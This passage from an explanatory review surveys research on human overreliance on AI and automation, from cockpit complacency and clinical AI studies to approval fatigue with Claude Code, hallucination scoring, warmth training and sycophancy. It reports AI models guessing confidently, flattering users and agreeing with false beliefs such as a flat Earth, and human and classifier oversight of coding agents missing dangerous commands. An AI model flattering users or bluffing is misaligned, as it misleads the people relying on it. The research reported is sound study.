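Raees and Papangelis found that researchers disagree about what to measure. From 729 search results, they kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view, and two the dominance view. Thirteen studies reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so researchers have looked harder for overreliance.

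Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers whom researchers recruit and pay online. Seven used a simulated AI. This limits how far the findings apply to careful professionals.

Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. The negative results are less discouraging than they sound because they include studies of harder tasks and bad first impressions, which are not plausible remedies.

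Most of the experiments also used tasks with a fixed right answer and advice that a person could accept or reject. Chatbot conversations seldom work like that. The user may ask six questions, copy a paragraph from one reply and a date from another, and rewrite both. Researchers often have no first answer to record and no single piece of advice to mark right or wrong.

### Looking for overreliance in how people work

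One way to measure overreliance is to observe what people do while they work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three tasks and a chatbot built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible wrong information and to defend it if anyone objected. They planted 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice.

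For the summary and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the survival task, the score reflected how much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and checked which groups came from people with high or low scores.

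They found five patterns. When planning the trip, people with high scores typically copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs that they didn't edit. People with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the pasted text. Low scorers were also more likely to start by reading the task itself, and to edit particular words and sentences instead of moving large blocks of text. In the survival task, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item, while low scorers read its reply and then ranked the items themselves.

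The fifth pattern looks like caution. Nine participants paused, typed a sceptical question to the chatbot, and then accepted its answer. They noticed that something might be wrong, but raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the error. One of the high scorers recalled discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

Systems could in principle use behaviour of this kind to warn users before harm is done, but the evidence so far is thin. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They also gave each stretch of activity the score for the whole task, so a careful minute in a careless session counted as careless. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so some of the copying may reflect hurry.

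Pasting a chatbot's paragraph unread is overreliance only if the paragraph is wrong. Heavy pasting goes with bad results when the chatbot's answers are full of planted errors, but it would usually produce good work in less time if the chatbot were very accurate. Software that records only the user's behavior can detect a lack of checking, but not whether the text contained errors.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

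Experimenters often decide how often the AI is wrong. The experiment by He and colleagues had the AI give wrong advice on two of every six questions, so that there would be enough errors to measure how people respond to them. When Suzgun and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on news questions, it made about one error in 22 answers. Someone who answered 20 such questions with its help would see, on average, less than one wrong answer, and that answer would count towards RSR only if the person had first got the question right. Even with two wrong answers in six, one person's RSR for a set of questions can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is undefined if the person first got neither of those two questions right.

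The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formulas for RAIR, RSR or the wrong-advice acceptance rate, because each is a share of cases where the advice was right or of cases where it was wrong. A rate measured in the laboratory may still not apply elsewhere. If the hotel AI made five errors per 100 reviews instead of 20, and the woman still accepted 85 per cent of them, she would accept about four wrong verdicts instead of 17.

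An 85 per cent acceptance rate in an experiment might not hold in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. If people check less when errors are rarer, laboratory rates underestimate how often they accept wrong answers in ordinary use. Other features of the experiments, such as low stakes, could make the rates too high. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer to a logic puzzle loses at most a small bonus, while a pharmacist who accepts a wrong answer could lose her licence.

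People outside the laboratory also choose when to ask a chatbot. If they mostly ask about things they don't know, they will rarely start with a right answer and give it up. RSR would then measure little of the harm, which would depend largely on whether they can recognise a wrong answer to a question they couldn't have answered themselves.

Experiments are more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating absolute rates of overreliance. If researchers randomly assign half the participants to see explanations and the two halves then differ by more than chance would explain, the explanations caused the difference, at least for those people, those questions and that error rate. An absolute figure such as 79.8 per cent is harder to apply to a hospital. To find the hospital's own rate, someone would have to identify which of the system's outputs were wrong and check what staff did with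 each one. If one output in 22 is wrong, finding 50 errors would require checking about 1,100 outputs.

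## How people stop watching a machine that is usually right

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used simulated cockpits to test whether people check a machine less closely when it rarely fails. They call this "automation complacency."

The pharmacist can gradually stop checking her program's doses carefully because errors are rare and other work is pressing. Suppose the program gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and she handles 1,000 prescriptions a week. If she checks every dose, she finds about one error a week. If the manufacturer then makes the program ten times as accurate, she finds about one every ten weeks. For all the other prescriptions, a quick glance leads to the same result as a careful check, because the dose was already right. Meanwhile, the phone rings and the queue grows, and customers complain at once if she neglects them. Her attention gradually shifts to them, and since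 nothing bad follows, she has no reason to shift it back. Then the program misplaces a decimal point while she is on the phone, and she misses the error.

Better software could therefore make her worse at catching the errors that remain. Her checks pay off less often, and she gets less practice at recognising a wrong dose. Steadiness may matter as well as accuracy, because a program that had a bad morning every week would keep reminding her to look. (She may also have good reasons to check less, since checking takes time, but her attention can drift without any such calculation.)

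### Steady automation and a second task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor an automated system differently when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

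After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation performed steadily were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the people whose automation varied in performance. This comparison shows that people watch a machine less closely when its performance doesn't vary. It doesn't show that they watch a better machine less closely, because the steady condition included poor automation as well as good.

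The effect also depended on people having another task. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. A dependable machine may therefore make people complacent only when other work competes for their attention, as the phone and the queue do for the pharmacist.

### Following an aid against the instruments

Complacency most naturally explains omission errors, where the machine gives no warning. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also tested whether people would follow a wrong instruction when the correct information was on the same screen. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

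Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to steer, respond when a gauge entered its red zone, and press a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for another six.

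| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. The aid's users still did better overall, because they gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where the aid failed. But that total counts every event equally, and in a real cockpit a missed event might be as serious as an engine fire.

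By their own estimates, the students undertrusted the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events and gave the right directive 94 per cent of the time, but on average they put both figures at about 82 per cent. Overtrust in the strict sense therefore can't explain why they followed most of its wrong directives.

People may stop watching partly because they feel less responsible for it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Students who thought the aid had given many wrong directives made fewer errors. (Skitka states the opposite in her summary, but the correlations she reports are negative.) It is unclear whether distrust led these students to check the gauges more, because students who checked more would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

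### Warnings, colleagues and experience

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives, told another that they must, and told a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid both.

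Neither a second crew member, nor the word "Verify", nor the order to check every directive reduced either kind of error. The lesson about the two kinds of error reduced only commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 among those who had heard only that they could check. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of a possible six.

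The lesson helped with only one kind of error, probably because a directive from the aid serves as a cue to check. A student who remembers the lesson can look at the gauge each time the aid directs her to press a button. Nothing prompts her to look when the aid gives no directive, so to avoid omission errors she has to keep watching throughout the flight. The second crew member also had a competing task, a set of 75 multiplication problems.

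Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which Aviation Today also describes, a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may play a part, because a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has missed something before he suspects the computer.

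Experience only partly protects doctors from following an AI's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

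### Pathologists under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a more recent clinical study, found much lower figures, partly because it measured something narrower. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

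One common DNA test requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found a similar rate, 6 to 11 per cent, in studies from other medical fields.

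The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the share of bad advice that the experts followed could be higher. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, the experts would have seen 140 wrong estimates between them, and the 38 changes would be 27 per cent of those. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who judge a difficult image twice don't always give the same answer. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study can't show how often that happened.

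Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 on their own would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice.

Like the cockpit aid, the AI helped overall. The experts' estimates were off by an average of about 12 percentage points with it and about 14 without it. But at the 25 per cent line, it led experts to abandon a right judgment in 38 cases and to correct a wrong one in only 29.

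Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But they ended in larger errors under the countdown, with the final estimate off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 points without it. That difference is tentative because the estimates varied widely and each group had only 19. Across all the images, the experts moved further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time, as measured by a version of the weight of advice, which rose on average from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts moved less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure from a heavy caseload, which a countdown may not reproduce.

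### Errors that attention doesn't catch

People can also miss a machine's errors while paying attention. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, asking 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves. The first three were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of them wrong.

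A good start did not make workers careless: those who had first seen three correct suggestions caught about as many of the later errors as those who had first seen three wrong ones. But this was a weak test of complacency. Three correct answers are a short record, and the system was then wrong four times in seven, so it was not usually right. The workers also had only one task, and Parasuraman and colleagues had found no complacency in that condition either.

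The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82 per cent of wrong digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the accounting rules to see the mistake, they caught only 31 per cent. Inattentive workers should miss wrong digits too, so inattention can't account for most of the missed rule-based errors. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was so small or because, as Beck and colleagues suggest, people were already doing their best.

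Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the researchers expected, this made them accept more wrong suggestions. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 for the other workers. Attitudes had a clearer effect, as workers who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall.

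### Approving an agent's requests

Many programmers now have a monitoring job much like the ones in the cockpit experiments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93 per cent of the requests, according to an Anthropic figure relayed in a March 2026 blog post, Flowhat's *Why Anthropic Added Auto Mode to Claude Code*. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts safe actions from dangerous ones) takes over most of the approving.

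An approval rate, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether users rejected the right requests. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a user who read every one carefully would approve nearly all of them. Better models, different users or different kinds of request could have produced the rise from 93 to 97 per cent, so it doesn't show that people became careless with experience.

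The software vendor Hyrax relays the results of a test in which people reviewed disguised dangerous commands. They blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This steep fall is consistent with fading attention, although the people who reach a fiftieth request may differ from those who stop sooner.

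Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because even fresh reviewers let through about five in six dangerous commands. Like Beck's workers with the accounting rules, they may have looked at the command and failed to see what was wrong with it. More breaks or stronger reminders would do little to help a reviewer who can't recognise the danger.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but the two rates measure different things. Users often reject a plan because they want something else done, so the rejection rate for plans is weak evidence of how well they would spot a dangerous command.

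Users may therefore be right to expect the next request to be harmless and still be poor at catching a dangerous one. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicize this weakness, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. In the same test, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than people did. It missed the other 116, and in auto mode the user may never see a request that would let her stop them.

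## Why fluent and confident answers are believed

A reviewer who can't tell whether a command is dangerous has to rely on other cues, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. They can't judge the content of the answer, so they go by whether it is fluent, detailed and confident, whether it responds to what they asked, and whether it sounds friendly.

These cues are informative when the speaker is a person. Suppose a father asks a pharmacist how much of a medicine to give his six-year-old. If she doesn't know, she will probably hesitate or look it up, because she could lose her licence for inventing a dose that harmed the child. A quick and exact answer is therefore some evidence that she knows. If she also brings up the asthma he mentioned, she has evidently thought about his child. Her friendliness is better evidence that she means well than that she is right.

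A chatbot can give an exact dose as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, and it faces no professional penalty for a wrong answer. It may mention asthma simply because the word was in the question. Its fluency is an even weaker sign of accuracy. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Good grammar appears on almost every page of that text, but a particular fact may appear only once, so the model can write fluently about things it gets wrong.

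### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season.

Part of the explanation is pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues imagine giving the model a list of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and asking it to sort the true from the false. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes its own answers must be at least roughly twice its error rate on this sorting task. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will sort about half of the statements about that birthday wrongly. Doubling that rate means nearly all of the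 birthdays it writes itself will be wrong, which matches the 364 in 365 chance that a random date is wrong.

Models are also unreliable on facts that appear only once in their training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no mistakes. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

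Developers could use later stages of training to teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, just as exams encourage students to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing a birthday than by abstaining, even though the guess has only a one in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

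### What a penalty would change

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points instead of nothing. The average score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, the examiner has to set the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

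| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess has a better expected score than not answering, but if each one loses 3 points, a model that is 70 per cent sure should say that it doesn't know.

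The choice of scoring can reverse the ranking of real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the test of factual knowledge that Oumi used for Google's summaries. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The older model wins on accuracy by two percentage points, but only 24 per cent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46 per cent for the newer model. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the newer model would win, scoring −4 per 100 questions to the older model's −51.

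In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading 2025 models how each question would be scored. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly enough. They report that at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so the models would have done better to answer nothing. A score below zero means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9.

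They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of right answers, so a company that ranked its models by accuracy alone would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and they blame tests that the whole field uses. But developers still choose what to train for. OpenAI released a model that declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, even though most of the usual tests would have counted those responses as failures.

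### Why the guesses sound sure

A grader who checked only the date would give "possibly 10 September" the same point as "10 September". The scoring account is therefore a better explanation of why models guess than of why their guesses sound so certain.

The tone probably comes more from another stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people comparing answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. A plausible but made-up answer can then score higher than an admission of ignorance.

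A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by its delivery, as a user does. Training on such ratings will therefore favour whatever people find convincing. As training makes answers more convincing, users can infer less from a confident tone about whether an answer is right.

There is less evidence for this step than for the scoring account. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* cites work from 2024 for the raters' preference, and the 2026 test of four models measured overconfidence without tracing it to a stage of training. The models seem to have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. Developers could in principle use this information to make uncertain answers sound less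 confident.

### A chatbot that recommended ginger

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people more willing to believe false information. They asked 477 people to help test what they said was a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and sent it to the assistant, which gave a false answer. Some participants got a highly conversational assistant and others a less conversational one. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

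People put more trust in the more conversational assistant, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. In McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), Sundar suggests that a conversational reply is persuasive because it is "hyper-specific" to the user's question and so seems tailored.

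Liao and Sundar's explanation is that the conversational style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. That assumption would be a good reason to doubt a machine's advice about a marriage, but it has little to do with whether ginger treats cancer. People who dropped it therefore had no better reason to believe the claim about ginger.

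This explanation is less certain than the effect. Liao and Sundar gave a different one in an earlier conference abstract, which describes the same design and number of participants. There, they wrote that the conversational style worked by giving people more of a sense that somebody was there.

The experiment also tested ways to check the answer. Participants saw one of four versions of the assistant:

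- one with no means of checking
- one with a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- one with a verification button that they had to click before continuing
- one with a verification button that they could click if they wished

Nearly half of the participants who could check the answer did so. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who clicked by choice may have been more suspicious to begin with, so their lower ratings don't prove that checking changed their minds. The compulsory button is a fairer test because everyone who saw it had to click.

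Two styles and four versions make eight fairly small groups of about 60 people each. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they rated a false claim about cancer but didn't have to choose a treatment based on it.

### Friendly models make more mistakes

Liao and Sundar varied the style of the answers but kept them false. In practice, making a chatbot friendlier may also change how often it is wrong.

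In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, adding empathy and validation while keeping the content the same as far as possible. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. All five models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024.

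The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise was largest on the medical questions, at 8.6 points. (The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to particular conditions, since none of the four tests shows an average rise that large.)

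The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user writes that they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, but the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Any retraining might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests might not notice the problem. Developers can also make a model warmer by instructing it to be warm, without retraining it. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports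 that this also increased errors in the two models tested, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone believed it. If friendliness also makes users less critical, it raises both the error rate and the share of errors that users accept, which are two factors in the formula for harm. Suppose a friendlier chatbot's error rate rises from 15 to 22 per cent, and its users accept 60 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 50. They then accept about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, up from 7.5. The acceptance rates in this example are assumed, and experiments are needed to test how friendliness affects them.

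### When the chatbot agrees

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Human raters encourage it because they prefer answers that agree with them, according to work by Sharma and colleagues cited in *The System Hallucination Scale*.

Cheng and colleagues published the best-known recent experiments on sycophancy in Science in 2026. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that when people asked for advice, AI models were 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm their existing view. Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. They also preferred the sycophantic models to more candid ones, even when the flattering advice was bad. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* adds that sycophancy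 made users trust and depend on the models more.

An AI's agreement is particularly misleading because agreement normally counts as evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she was right in a quarrel, and asks a friend who judges such things correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the friend takes her side, she can reasonably raise her estimate to 80 per cent. Suppose she instead asks a chatbot that sides with its user in 90 per cent of cases where the user is right and 70 per cent of cases where the user is wrong. Its agreement should raise her estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent, but if she treats the chatbot like the friend, she will raise it to 80 per cent.

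Some common measures of overreliance miss the harm done by sycophantic chatbots, which mostly confirm wrong answers people already hold and rarely talk them out of right ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) leave out cases where the person and the AI are both wrong at the start, so a chatbot could strengthen many false beliefs without affecting either score.

People may be influenced by an AI's flattery even when they notice it. In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, learners who perceived their AI tutor as more sycophantic also reported regulating their own learning less and depending on the tutor more. These are correlations, so it is equally possible that dependent learners invite more flattery.

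### Liking an answer and acting on it

Most of this evidence concerns whether people like or believe an answer, not whether they act on it. How people judge an answer can differ from how they act, as it did for the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

Some people say they would accept less accuracy for a more pleasant tool. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) asked 173 Americans whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect or misleading information". On a scale from 1 to 5, those who used both tools every day averaged 3.5, and those who used only Google every day averaged 2.7. An average of 3.5 is halfway between neutrality and agreement, so even the first group agreed only weakly. The answers also don't show what people would do with a particular claim that might be false, since someone who enjoys using ChatGPT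 might still look up a drug dose elsewhere.

An older and much smaller experiment did observe people's behaviour. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) asked 16 people to complete tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with help from two assistants built on GPT-4. One could draw on the software's documentation and gave more accurate instructions. Participants did not rate it significantly higher than the other, though with only 16 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. They also often followed wrong instructions word for word. They need not have especially liked the assistant to do this, because they didn't know the software well enough to recognise a bad instruction, and following it was the obvious next step.

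Some experiments, however, have found that a human-like style makes no difference to how credible people find an answer, including when they read identical text in different interfaces. The results may conflict partly because researchers change different things, such as giving a chatbot a name and a face or making its replies more conversational. Either change may add little to text that is already fluent and confident.

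Even if style doesn't affect whether people accept an answer, it can increase total harm, because people who enjoy a tool use it more often.

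## When accepting an answer is easier than checking it

Someone who suspects that a chatbot's answer is wrong still has to decide whether checking it is worth the trouble. Checking pays when:

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can cancel a hotel booking free of charge. If the answer is wrong, she loses $50. The chatbot gets 5 per cent of such questions wrong, and reading the hotel's terms would expose a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. The check is therefore worth 5% × 80% × $50, or $2. It would take her five minutes, which costs $2.50 if she values her time at $30 an hour, so she does better to accept the answer. If the booking is a $5,000 holiday and she could lose all of it, the check is worth $200 and she does better to read the terms.

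| | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Loss | Value of the check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | 5% | 80% | $50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Expensive holiday | 5% | 80% | $5,000 | $200.00 | $2.50 |
| Less reliable chatbot | 10% | 80% | $50 | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| Terms she can barely follow | 5% | 10% | $50 | $0.25 | $2.50 |
| Thirty-second glance at the terms | 5% | 20% | $50 | $0.50 | $0.25 |

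A quick glance can be worthwhile even when a thorough check is not. When the stakes are high enough, she hardly needs to know the error rate, because checking the holiday terms is worthwhile unless the chatbot is wrong less than once in 1,600 answers.

### When accepting without checking is sensible

Suppose she makes 100 of the $50 bookings. If she accepts every answer, about five will be wrong and she will lose $250. If she checks every answer, she will spend $250 worth of time, miss one of the five errors, and lose another $50. Accepting everything costs her $50 less, although an experimenter would record a wrong-advice acceptance rate of 100 per cent.

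She has over-relied on the chatbot five times, but she hasn't done anything foolish. She would deserve blame if she had misjudged one of the quantities, for example by assuming an error rate of 5 per cent when it was 20, or by treating the holiday like another cheap hotel. (The sum also assumes that she bears the loss herself, which people who decide on behalf of others often don't.)

Even some researchers who worry about deference support this defence of it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. This differs from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem. Shaw and Nave describe surrender as "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself may be the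 best policy.

Few people calculate like this before they believe a chatbot. They may still roughly weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If so, they should check more when checking is easier or when a right answer is worth more. If overreliance is instead a fixed habit, neither change should make much difference.

### Mazes and bonuses

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone.

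When the AI gave only its suggestion, people accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance, because a wrong route visibly passed through a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route changed colour where it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit.

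Larger mazes take more effort to check, but people who check them are also more likely to make a mistake, so the higher overreliance in larger mazes doesn't prove that people chose to check less. The experiment on bonuses is better evidence of a choice. Its 114 participants solved equally large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher.

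These results count against the idea that overreliance is a fixed habit. But anyone with enough patience can check a maze solution, which isn't true of an answer about drug interactions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from affecting the results by not giving the AI a human-like manner and telling participants nothing about its accuracy. Trust may matter more with a friendly commercial chatbot.

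### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult the chatbot GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

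In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Access therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong (the paper's summary gives 15).

The AI was wrong about half of the time, but people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. If they had behaved the same way whatever the AI's error rate, access would have made them worse off only if the AI was wrong on more than 64 per cent of the puzzles. On a test that most people fail, people can do better by following a poor adviser, even indiscriminately.

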